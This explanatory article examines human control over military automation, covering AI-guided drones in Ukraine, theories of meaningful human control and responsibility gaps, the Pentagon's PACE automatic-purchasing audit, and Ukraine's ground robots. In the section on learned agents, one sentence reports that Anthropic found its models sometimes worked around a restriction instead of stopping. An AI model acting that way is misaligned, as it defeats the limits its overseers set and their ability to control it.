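# Human control over highly automated military logistics, production and weapons systems

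## What is being automated and what human control means

Human control over military automation is the ability of people to direct and stop the machines and software that armed forces use, and to answer for what those systems do. Some of this automation is old, such as torpedoes and cruise missiles that steer themselves part of the way to a target, and the automatic defences some warships carry against incoming missiles. More recently, software has spread into nearly everything else, including buying parts, moving supplies, building drones, picking out targets, and steering a weapon through the last seconds of an attack. Public argument mostly concerns the *autonomous weapon system*, a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. But many decisions come before a weapon is used, and people can lose control at any stage.

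### One strike, followed backwards

On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and hit a wall. The debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and several others, and they believe they can prove that Russia lets artificial intelligence choose the final target, according to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), a Norwegian summary of reporting by The New York Times. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the wreckage contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, with unencrypted object-recognition software on it. These findings come from one side in the war and concern its enemy's weapon. The software also shows only that the drone could pick out an object, and does not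 rule out that an operator approved the choice.

Software now guides many drones through the last stretch of flight, so they can still hit their targets when jamming (radio noise) cuts the link to the pilot. Ukraine adopted this on a large scale in 2025 for its short-range FPV drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, and in 2026 for larger fixed-wing drones, according to the newsletter Trench Art. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes how onboard computers in Ukraine's long-range drones match roads and rivers against stored satellite images when satellite navigation fails, then take over from manual guidance for the final approach.

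Software can also help with the earlier step of choosing a target. Videos from a Ukrainian National Guard corps show a display on which software draws green boxes around possible targets and purple ones around those it has already recognised. The operator approves an attack with the cursor and the box turns red, according to OSINTukraine (2025), a blog relaying a report in the German newspaper Bild. A person decides whether to attack, but bases that decision on what the software has detected. In *Znaishov*, a Radio Svoboda report on Ukrainian forces, Martyshchenko quotes a user delighted that the software detects targets a kilometre away that a person may not see at all.

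Drones must be brought within range before they can be used, and AI can affect which units receive them. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan includes a logistics program that determines which convoy moves first among the military uses of AI. An officer may sign the schedule, but it still determines which unit has drones the next day.

Ukrainian firms build target recognition and last-mile guidance into standalone modules, compact chips that fit anything from a small FPV drone to a long-range one, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Long before a pilot touches the drone, the people who install the module and those who write its software help decide whether the drone can finish an attack alone and what it will treat as a target.

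The chain starts with an order for drone motors, cameras, batteries and computers. A buyer can place the order, or purchasing software can do so within limits that a person set earlier. The order determines how many drones there will be and, through the choice of chip, what they can do without a pilot, although nobody chooses whom to attack at this stage.

### Which human, and when

Remotely controlled machines, decision-support systems and autonomous weapons are easy to confuse. A *remotely controlled* machine is uncrewed but not autonomous, because a person steers it from a distance. A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and recommends an action, which a person must still order. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, can act without a further order.

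Military writers usually describe a person's role in terms of a loop. A human *in the loop* must approve each action, a human *on the loop* can watch and stop it, and a human *out of the loop* has no part in it once it begins. The terms describe moments better than machines, because a single flight can include all three. An FPV pilot might fly the drone out by remote control, approve a target that the software has boxed, watch the approach with a chance to break it off, and then lose the link and all control. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls the current stage "task-level autonomy", meaning automatic tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance without a fully independent machine. How much it matters that the pilot has no control over the last kilometre depends on what can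 change during it. Very little can change around a tank in an empty field, but much more can around a car on a city street.

The phrase "a human in the loop" also does not specify which human. An operator controls a single action, such as whether a particular drone attacks a particular target at a given moment. A commander controls a force by deciding which units go where, with which weapons and under what rules. Political institutions (governments, parliaments, courts) control both operators and commanders, because they decide which weapons the armed forces may have and whom those forces obey.

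One of these kinds of control can be present without the others. If the investigators are right about Zaporizhzhia, no operator controlled the end of that flight, yet a commander still chose to launch the drone and a state still chose to field it. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal, describes a disputed Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their own communications link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human part in the final decision. The claim comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine fields no weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. If the test took place, whoever ran it may have had firm control of the drones while the country's stated policy did not constrain their use.

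An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that people have most control over an autonomous weapon during political decisions and early development, and least when somebody uses it, so an inquiry that looks only at the moment of use will often find nobody in control. This is a good guide for investigators but a weaker one for preventing harm, because designers can decide what kinds of object a drone attacks but cannot know who will be standing at a petrol station on a particular morning.

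### Meaningful human control

The phrase that dominates the debate grew out of a complaint about vagueness. British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. A 2011 doctrine note from their own defence ministry nevertheless called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its sensors alone, and held that this could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper from a British campaign group on weapons law, pointed out that some human always sets some of a weapon's parameters, so a bare promise of "human control" rules out very little. The group asked for *meaningful* human control, with at least these elements:

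- **Information.** The operator and planners know the target area, why something has come up as a target, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there.
- **Action.** A person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

These requirements apply to each individual attack, so a general permission to find targets would not meet them. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt. The Ukrainian display with its coloured boxes easily meets the requirement for action but is weak on information, at least for an operator who cannot see what is in the box.

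Liu and Xu (2025) acknowledge in *Human-controllable AI*, a survey of the concept, that meaningful human control still has no agreed definition. The US Defense Department uses a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not specify a degree of control. Broadly, meaningful human control requires that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a system to direct it and answer for what it does.

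Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most developed philosophical account of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They draw on a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They suggest that a weapon can be part of that process, and from this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

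*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. For example, it would register children at the target if they were there but not if they were absent, and its behaviour would change as the humans' reasons required. The requirement covers how the system would behave if the facts were different, because a system can perform well using a bad method. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background. A drone that has found fifty fuel trucks may likewise have learned the outline of any tanker, including one that carries milk.

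*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this requirement can go unmet without bad intent, when programmers know the machine's limits but assume that its use is the commander's business, while commanders accept responsibility but overrate the machine because they have trained with it too little.

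If the Zaporizhzhia drone's software looked only for a type of building or vehicle, it could not have turned away had families been queuing at the pumps. It would then fail the tracking condition as most people would want it applied. But the condition depends on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for military gain can satisfy both conditions for meaningful human control, because the weapon is doing what that commander wants. If the sender wanted the station hit regardless of who was there, the drone was under meaningful human control, at least until it hit the wall. The concept identifies attacks for which somebody can fairly be blamed, including some atrocities.

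The unencrypted code helps investigators work out what the drone was looking for, but it does not let them trace the drone's actions to a person who understood the software and accepted responsibility for releasing it over a city.

Scholars disagree about how close to the attack that person must be. Peter Asaro, a philosopher critical of these weapons, holds that a human must decide near the time of each attack. Mark Roorda, who writes on military targeting, thinks proper planning before launch can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that existing procedures give commanders the understanding this requires. Before launch, an officer would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its behaviour around civilians, the chance of switching it off in time and the risk that the enemy tampers with its software. Their doubt seems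 well placed, because much of what armed forces now call human control consists of decisions made in advance by people who will not see the result.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Some philosophers think no amount of planning can rule out a *responsibility gap*, meaning a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine's behaviour lay outside anyone's control or foresight. Sparrow (2007) gave the standard military example in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for its own reasons, and asks who should be tried for the crime.

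1. In a just war, someone must be able to answer for the deaths. Sparrow regards this as the least respect owed to an enemy, and without it the rules on sparing civilians bind nobody.
2. The programmers cannot answer unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer of the system's limits, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control.
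3. The commander can answer for a weapon that merely strays, as an artillery shell does. But the more the machine really picks its own targets, the less the order determines what happens, and the less fair the blame.
4. The machine cannot answer, because responsibility makes sense only for something we could punish, and punishment only for something that can suffer.
5. So nobody can fairly answer, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

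Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their officers do not fully control them, but not independently enough to be morally responsible for what they do.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use that comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings by children whom the group abducted and armed in central Africa. They argue that anyone who gives a deadly task to someone unfit for it is negligent and therefore responsible for the result. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also places responsibility in the chain of command.

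For any weapon now in use, this looks like the stronger argument. Sparrow himself grants that the systems of his day were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go wrong, and a drone that runs an object recogniser has no ends of its own. Simpson and Müller concede a smaller gap. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a certain load and a certain flood, its *tolerance level*, and if a once-in-300-years flood brings it down, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Weapons can fail in the same blameless way. Simpson and Müller leave it to public authorities to decide how much failure is tolerable, which puts a good part of the responsibility for robots' errors on political institutions.

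Two of Sparrow's side remarks have held up better than his main argument. He predicted that the enemy would target the radio link to a human supervisor early, and that this would push armies to do without the supervisor. Jamming in Ukraine has created that pressure. He also noticed that the problem remains even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon marked hostile relies on whatever produced the icon, and the same is true of an operator who clicks on a purple box.

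### Command instead of control

A 2026 proposal would drop the word "control" altogether. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that constant human supervision defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine: it slows decisions and depends on links that an enemy can jam. Armies already have a way of directing subordinates they cannot watch, called *mission command*. The commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate works out the rest. The proposal extends this to machines. (Kate Devitt coined "meaningful human command" in 2023 for something narrower, instructions fixed in advance and modelled on the directives patients leave about their medical care.)

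Humans would exercise control mainly through orders given beforehand, rather than by operating the machine directly. Training and certification would have to do much of what supervision does now. Accountability would depend more on the controls and norms of a whole military unit than on one person's ability to intervene. Hepworth and colleagues see no responsibility gap, because a machine's deployment always results from a chain of human decisions. They also say it would be hard to name a fully autonomous weapon successfully deployed so far, though the reports from Zaporizhzhia and Chasiv Yar cast some doubt on this.

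Hepworth and colleagues' own example shows the difficulty. In a fictional battle, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle and picks one of three routes that the vehicle offers. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message fails to send in a radio dead zone, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once the message gets through. They count this as disciplined initiative, a quality expected of good subordinates under mission command.

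It would be with a human driver, who would know why the limit was there and could judge that the soldier's life mattered more. Hepworth and colleagues admit that nobody has yet measured, or even defined, a machine's understanding of a mission. Unit-level accountability is also hard to reconcile with tracing, which requires at least one person who understands the system and takes responsibility for what it does. The example is also a mild one, since the vehicle carries a patient. If an armed machine relaxed its limits while out of contact, the commander's approval would come after the shooting. For weapons, the proposal would have to separate the limits a machine may relax when it loses contact from those it may never relax, such as the area in which it may fire. Someone above the commander would have to set the limits that may never be relaxed.

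## The Pentagon's automatic purchasing of spare parts

The US military has let software sign contracts since 2004, within limits that people set beforehand. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) buys nearly all the consumable goods that American forces use and most of their spare parts, about five million different items. In May 2004 it introduced the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation (PACE) program to make routine purchases of up to $100,000. The agency had few contracting staff and wanted them free for harder work, such as negotiating long-term contracts. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Controls Governing the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation System Need Improvement* (2012) draws on an audit of three years of PACE's purchases and gives an unusually full account of how a military system can spend money without anyone looking at what it buys.

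### How PACE placed an order

1. A purchase request arrived and PACE checked it against exclusion tables, which listed particular items, classes of goods, priorities and projects. The tables could keep a request away from the software altogether, or let the software collect quotes but leave the choice to a person.
2. PACE posted the request on an online bid board, usually for 14 days. For purchases of up to $3,000 it could start judging quotes after three.
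3. It considered only quotes that matched the terms of the request exactly, from suppliers that the government had not barred. Some purchases were open only to small businesses.
4. A pricing formula tested whether the quote was reasonable, taking into account the quantity, the passage of time and the lowest price paid in the last 12 months.
5. If everything passed, PACE issued the order and affixed the electronic signature of a contracting officer, an official with legal authority to commit the government's money. If something failed, usually the price, the request dropped out to a human buyer.

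A 2006 guide from one of the agency's supply centres said that a "successful PACE item is never viewed by a buyer". In fiscal years 2008 to 2010 (October 2007 to September 2010), PACE processed 538,574 awards worth $2.19 billion, 333,304 of them without any human involvement.

| Type of award | Who decided | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, up to $3,000 | Software alone | 241,891 | $199 million |
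| Fully automatic, up to $100,000 | Software alone | 91,413 | $1,312 million |
| Second look | Software proposed a supplier, a buyer chose | 177,102 | $569 million |
| Buyer-assisted | A buyer | 28,085 | $115 million |
| Unlabelled | Unknown | 83 | $1 million |

The software alone therefore spent more than two thirds of the money. It also worked as designed, with no error rate above 0.5% in the auditors' tests of its data and logic. The auditors' objections concerned the rules it followed and the people who were supposed to monitor it.

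### The dispute over signatures

A contracting officer agreed once, at the start, to let PACE use his or her signature. After that, the officer received no notice of an award before or after the program signed it.

The auditors concluded that this broke two federal laws as well as the government's purchasing regulations. Under the Government Paperwork Elimination Act of 1998, an electronic signature must identify a particular person and indicate that this person approves the information in the message. The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 requires that the person intend to sign the record. The auditors reasoned that nobody can approve a document, or intend to sign it, without having seen it. They therefore questioned whether the agency had properly formed any of the 333,304 contracts, which were worth more than $1.5 billion.

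DLA refused to stop. Its lawyers replied that it did not matter whether officers knew about each order, because the purpose of an automatic system was to work without them. They relied on a provision of the 2000 act that recognises an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing its action at the time, so long as the action is legally attributable to whoever it binds. On this view, the officer is like a client who instructs an agent. The officer must know the rules under which PACE buys, and by accepting them consents to every order that follows from them. The Pentagon's director of procurement policy and its general counsel's office both agreed with the agency.

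The inspector general was not persuaded, because an order binds the United States government and only a contracting officer acting within his or her authority can do that. Knowing in general how PACE works does not amount to approving a particular contract.

DLA's reading of the 2000 act is hard to dismiss, because the act's definition of an electronic agent fits PACE closely. But a contract can be binding without anybody having exercised judgement over it. The dispute resembles the one between Asaro and Roorda over how close to an attack a human must decide. DLA in effect took Roorda's position that planning ahead can be enough. This is much easier to defend for purchases of bandages and headlamps than for attacks, because a bad purchase wastes money rather than killing people. Still, if an officer's control consists of knowing the rules, the rules have to be good and somebody has to check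 what they produce, and the auditors found problems with both the rules and the checking.

### Loose prices and late headlamps

For fully automatic awards above $3,000, PACE used the same percentage to judge whether a price was reasonable, whatever the size of the order. The public version of the audit blacks out the percentage, but its example of $22,500 on a $90,000 item implies 25%. An older Pentagon rule used the same figure, barring officers from buying a part from a sole supplier if its price had risen by 25% or more in a year. A quarter of a $3,000 order is only $750, but the same percentage can be expensive on large orders. More than 10,800 of the awards were for over $30,000.

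The auditors called the test "generally excessive" for all 91,413 awards, worth $1.3 billion, and recommended different limits for different sizes of order. They complained that DLA had no good way of knowing whether the government had overpaid, but they did not show that it had overpaid by any particular amount.

Staff at the Defense Logistics Agency were supposed to check automatic awards by reviewing a sample of each month's smaller purchases afterwards. The aviation centre in Richmond chose its sample mainly by value, so the sample included few automatic awards, and in September 2010 it included none. At the Philadelphia centre, which buys medical supplies and clothing among other things, reviewers examined 671 awards, 27 of which had gone through the automated system, PACE.

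The third centre, in Columbus, did review PACE awards every month, but it compared unit prices without considering the quantity ordered. One review, from December 2008, showed PACE's purchases costing 80% more in total than the purchases used for comparison, yet the centre reported no significant overpricing. The auditors thought the 80% figure was probably wrong because of the method, but they were worried that nobody had proposed any correction for awards that the centre's own reviewers had labelled unreasonable.

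Sampling by value suits automatic buying badly, because a loose rule affects every order that passes through it. The easiest way to find a loose rule is to check a random selection of ordinary orders. Sampling by value makes some sense when people do the buying, because one buyer's mistake usually affects one purchase and the big mistakes cost most.

PACE also handled some urgent orders. Military units rank their requests from 01, the most urgent, to 15. For items not in stock, DLA sent every 01 request and some 02 and 03 requests to emergency buyers, but left the rest to PACE because it doubted it had enough buyers to handle them. For 15,462 of these requests, the average wait was 23 days for a contract and 76 days for delivery. One request, for 40 medical headlamps costing $1,389 in total, waited 84 days for a contract, after which the supplier delivered within ten days.

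DLA said that it had looked into the auditors' examples and found legitimate reasons for the delays. The averages also make the software look less guilty than the headlamps do, since most of the wait came after the award. Emergency buyers could have saved at most about three weeks, unless they also found faster suppliers. (Getting supplies across the last few kilometres to troops under fire is a different problem, which Ukraine has begun to hand to ground robots.)

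### What DLA changed

By the time the audit came out, DLA had rewritten much of its policy. From November 2011, contracting officers had to train in PACE's rules and sign a statement naming the program as their electronic agent. Monthly price reviews had to include a representative sample of automatic awards, and a new twice-yearly inspection would cover the system's results, its price settings and the officers' training. A software upgrade let each supply chain choose its own percentage limit, and DLA planned another that would vary the limit with the size of the order. The agency accepted every recommendation except the one about signatures. The two sides still disagreed on that when the audit ended, and the inspector general asked the agency to reconsider by 5 July 2012.

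The Defense Logistics Agency's *Automated Procurement Systems Internal Controls (APSIC) Program* (2024), a clause in its purchasing rules, still provides for the inspections, which include checks on pricing logic, reviews of automated award files and analysis of price trends. It also covers the training and documentation of contracting officers. In 2012 that documentation included proof that officers had consented to the use of their signatures, so the agency appears to have kept relying on general consent and never to have required officers to approve each order.

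The agency was meanwhile replacing its older purchasing software with EProcurement, which the Pentagon cleared for full deployment in August 2012. Government testers could not confirm that DLA had robust defences against theft and fraud, according to *EProcurement*, a report from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E). As part of the approval, the agency agreed to a trial attack by a red team, a group that plays the adversary. Fixed rules can be exploited, because a supplier who works out the price limit can quote just below it every time.

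Giving the work back to people would not have solved every problem. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Defense Logistics Agency’s Purchases of Aviation Critical Safety Items* (2019) examined 85 contracts for parts whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Two had gone to suppliers that the military's engineers had not approved. For 31 contracts with dealers and distributors, staff had left out instructions to the inspectors or had not obtained papers tracing the part to an approved maker. DLA was supposed to check all such contracts again after the award but did not. Its officials blamed a lack of resources, the same reason that had led DLA to build PACE and later to leave urgent orders to it. The auditors did not choose the 85 contracts at random, so their findings cannot be used to calculate a general error rate.

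### Ten thousand orders a day

By November 2025 DLA was handling about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, told a conference (Nextgov, *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says*, 2025). PACE's 333,304 fully automatic awards over three years come to about 304 a day, or roughly 445 per working day. Roberts's figure is more than twenty times higher, but the two counts may not measure the same thing. The auditors counted new contracts from one program with a $100,000 ceiling, while Roberts's "contract orders" could include deliveries ordered automatically under long-term contracts that a person had negotiated. Measuring how far human judgement has receded would require separate counts of the two kinds of order.

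Roberts said the next step was to keep orders automatic "without having to kick out for a human to go and fix it". Under PACE, people took part in 38% of awards, in most cases because the software had stopped at something, usually a price. Those exceptions were the main occasions when anyone at DLA exercised judgement over an individual purchase.

Some exceptions come only from bad data or a badly designed form, and removing them does not reduce human control. DLA's supply centres already do this with small programs that follow written rules. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes a team of agency specialists who interview the staff doing a job, map its steps, and test the program under normal and faulty conditions before release. Mapping a process sometimes led the team to fix it before automating it. Across 20 tasks, including supplier notices and post-award paperwork, the programs processed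 more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours of work.

In July 2026 DLA opened a centre to speed up its adoption of AI, due to close after 18 months. *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations* (Goulait, 2026) quotes the centre's director, Major General Stephanie Howard, imagining AI agents that run in the background and flag what needs attention. An early aim is to cut steps from complicated procedures. The deputy director says that AI is meant to augment staff and never to replace them. Even if staff keep their jobs, cutting steps could remove some of their checks, because a step that feels like delay to the person waiting may be the one at which somebody compares the price.

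*‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that, according to the agency's chief information officer, nearly 200 bots using agentic AI were already running autonomously there by September. That number alone does not establish that any of them commits public money, because an autonomous bot might only fetch delivery dates.

### From written rules to learned agents

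PACE could buy a headlamp without human involvement, as an AI agent can, but it followed fixed rules. Given the same request, quotes and price history, it would make the same award every time. An auditor could read the rule, recalculate the result and find every other order to which the rule had applied. If the percentage was too generous, somebody could change one number. The fixed rules also made PACE rigid, because it had to reject a quote that departed from the request in any respect, even if the departure was sensible.

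An *AI agent* in the newer sense is a program, usually built on a language model, that receives a goal and some tools (a database, an email account, a purchasing form) and works out the steps itself. Its behaviour comes largely from training on examples, and nobody can list all the rules it follows. It might read a supplier's note about different packaging, ask a question and accept the offer, which PACE could not do. But testers can only try it on a selection of cases, and a small difference in wording may change what it does. It also follows written instructions less reliably than PACE follows its code. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its models had sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

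GovCIO Media's *AI's Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics* reports that management at the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) looked into tools such as ChatGPT and decided that its logistics work needed more accurate and more *deterministic* systems, which give the same output for the same input. The agents it had deployed by then worked in customer service and computer support, where the typical question is when a package will arrive. Determinism helps, but it does not make a system's reasoning understandable. The DLA also uses a model that flags vendors who might supply counterfeit or overpriced parts, based on their behaviour, past performance and patterns of fraud. Such a model can give a vendor the same score every day without anyone being able to say exactly why the score is high.

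The change weakens the defence that DLA gave in 2012. Its lawyers argued that an officer need not see each order, because the officer knew the rules by which PACE would decide. With a learned agent, the officer can know only the outer limits, such as a spending cap or a list of approved suppliers, which ordinary software can enforce from outside. Even the agent's makers can only estimate how it will choose within those limits. The 2000 act might well still cover such an agent, since its definition of an electronic agent does not mention fixed rules. The signature would then be as valid as before, even though the officer would know much less about how the agent would decide.

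For now, the agency describes a more modest role for AI. Roberts said in February 2026 that AI systems are not yet completely trustworthy and should help people decide without deciding for them, according to *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (Mahoney, 2026). In the Defense Logistics Agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), he described a coming "digital employee" that would assist staff, and AI that would gather scattered data so that procurement officers no longer had to. With these tools, a person would again make the purchasing decision, but would depend on a summary prepared by the machine. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit known as *automation bias*.

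Much larger purchases already raise the question of how far officials rely on such help. Robles (2026), in *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*, reports that a company has sued, alleging that the Army used AI improperly in awarding a contract 4,500 times PACE's ceiling. Civilian agencies face the same staffing pressure that DLA did. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts.

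Human review is less impractical for DLA. Spending one minute on each of 10,000 daily orders would take about 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people. But a minute is far too little time to judge the price of a valve, so the result would mostly be the kind of approvals the inspector general objected to, now given by a person. If the same 21 people spent an hour on each order they reviewed, they could examine about 167 a day, some chosen at random and others because the software had trouble processing them. They would need authority to suspend the rule or agent responsible for a problem. The reviewers in Columbus do not seem to have used such authority, if they had it.

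## Ukraine's ground robots and points system for supplies

Ukraine's armed forces now send robots along much of the last stretch of the supply line because Russian drones have made it too dangerous for drivers. They also use a points system to decide which units get extra equipment. A unit earns points for a robot's supply run as well as for destroying a tank.

Supplies normally change vehicles several times on the way to the front, according to Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026). Trucks take them to distribution points in the rear, pickups and then all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles take them further, and soldiers carry them the last stretch on foot. Each transfer makes the load smaller and adds to a pattern of movement that Russian reconnaissance can spot. Drones have also made units scatter and dig in, so there are more positions to supply, and units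 need more batteries, jammers and building materials. By May 2026, the "kill zone" along the front was 18 to 24 miles (about 30 to 40 kilometres) wide, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Some soldiers have had to walk 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions.

Ukraine uses ground robots where ordinary vehicles cannot go, to bring ammunition, food and water forward and carry wounded soldiers back. Some can move 200 to 300 kilograms under fire, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged one route too heavily mined and exposed for a conventional vehicle, so they sent a Bizon robot to fetch a wounded soldier. It drove about 12 kilometres each way on a 12-hour mission. An FPV drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the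 soldier survived.

### Running and counting the missions

Robots have changed who approves a supply run. Officers of Ukraine's Third Army Corps described a battle captain, who runs a unit's operations from its command post, working from a live picture that several units share. The captain coordinates those units directly, without waiting for approval through the chain of command, and junior officers decide how to carry out the commander's intent. An operator then steers the robot remotely. The unit logs the mission in DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battlefield management system, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, check the result.

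The defence ministry publishes monthly totals from DELTA. The figures up to August come from *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026* by the state-run outlet UNITED24 Media, and the rest come from its *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*, published on 8 December.

| Month in 2026 | Logistics and evacuation missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
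| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,664 |
| July | 19,940 |
| August | 25,143 |
| September and October together | about 59,900 |
| November | 31,769 |
| **Total** | **203,019** |

November's figure equals about one mission every 80 seconds. It is a claim by one side in the war, and the units that supply the data benefit from doing so. dev.ua's *The government has expanded the "Drone Army.Bonus" program* (2025) reports that the government decided in September 2025 to award points for supply runs by ground robots. Some of the later growth may come from units logging runs they would have made anyway. Much of it is probably real, though, because more units now have robots. Blaze Media's *Ukraine's robot operators now kill for 'e-points'* (2026) cites ministry figures of 167 units using them by spring 2026, up from 67 the previous November.

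Individual units also report steep growth. The 3rd Assault Brigade moved 30 tons a month by robot in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later, and says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. At 200 to 300 kilograms a load, moving 300 tons takes at least 1,000 trips a month. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handle up to 90% of deliveries. A battalion commander, Andrii Kupriianov, put the share for the whole Third Army Corps at about 80%, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). These units are among the keenest users (the 3rd Assault Brigade has an entire battalion for ground robots), so their shares are weak evidence of how much an ordinary brigade uses robots.

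Robot losses are heavy. Mines, drones, small-arms fire, bad ground and broken radio links frequently stop the robots. One Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions while six robots in succession set out to fetch him and never returned. The seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. Bidochko considers the loss of six robots justified because the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly through the same terrain. But the ministry counts completed missions, so its total would presumably include the successful rescue and leave out the six failed attempts.

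Russia's robots face the same dangers. Ukrainian drones hit 511 of them in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026), which also relies on DELTA. By late November, the Ukrainian claim for the year had passed 4,000. Yet the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally was only 3,213 for the whole period since 2022, as Vivdych (2026) notes in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. The counts may differ because DELTA's "struck" includes damaged vehicles that the General Staff leaves out. Either way, the size of the gap is a reason to treat DELTA's other totals as approximate.

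### Who is driving

Human operators control nearly all of this work remotely, and the defence ministry describes the vehicles as remotely operated. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and 2% are combat. Sparrow's responsibility gap does not arise here, because if a robot leaves a casualty behind or drives into a minefield, investigators can question the operator who steered it and the officer who chose the route, much as they could after a truck accident.

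Even the armed robots mostly have a person at the controls. In one remotely operated attack, a Droid TW-12.7 robot survived five hits by FPV drones before a sixth disabled it, according to its manufacturer. Software had a larger part in a July 2026 raid on the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of coast on the Black Sea. An uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun and an AI-assisted targeting system, and the robot engaged targets. The gun was a remotely operated module, so a person could have chosen each target, but "AI-assisted" may mean anything from steadying the aim to proposing whom to shoot.

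The weakness of remote control is the link between vehicle and operator, part of which may belong to a foreign company. During one autumn offensive, many of the Third Army Corps' unmanned systems relied on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink. A vehicle that depends wholly on its operator has to stop when the signal drops and wait until it returns, so the builders of ground robots have the same reason to add autonomy as the builders of attack drones. Autonomy would be less troubling in a supply robot, because one that drives itself badly loses its cargo or, at worst, its passenger.

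Operators can also work from increasingly far away. In an interview with RBC-Ukraine (2026), *Over 35 billion hryvnias of drones sold on Brave1 Market in a year*, Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said that aerial drone pilots used to sit beside their antennas, where an enemy drone could find them, but can now connect to the ground station from a bunker anywhere in the world. He said this had become standard for interceptor drones and was spreading to bombers.

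The Third Army Corps wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline personnel by the end of 2026, but the armed forces as a whole have not adopted this target. Trenches, debris and buildings still stop ground robots, and infantry do many things that robots cannot.

### From a video to a drone

Units get part of their equipment, including these robots, through the Army of Drones Bonus, better known as ePoints. Ukraine first tried the program in 2024, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, and moved it to a new digital ordering system in August 2025. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence* describes the procedure.

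1. A unit uploads video and photographs of a hit to DELTA. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, such as one from the attacking drone and one from a surveillance drone.
2. Reviewers check the evidence and credit the unit with points for each confirmed target. Brave1 and the Ministry of Digital Transformation are responsible for this step.
3. An authorised member of the unit opens Brave1 Market, an online catalogue that shows the unit's balance, and chooses among Ukrainian-made drones, jammers and ground robots.
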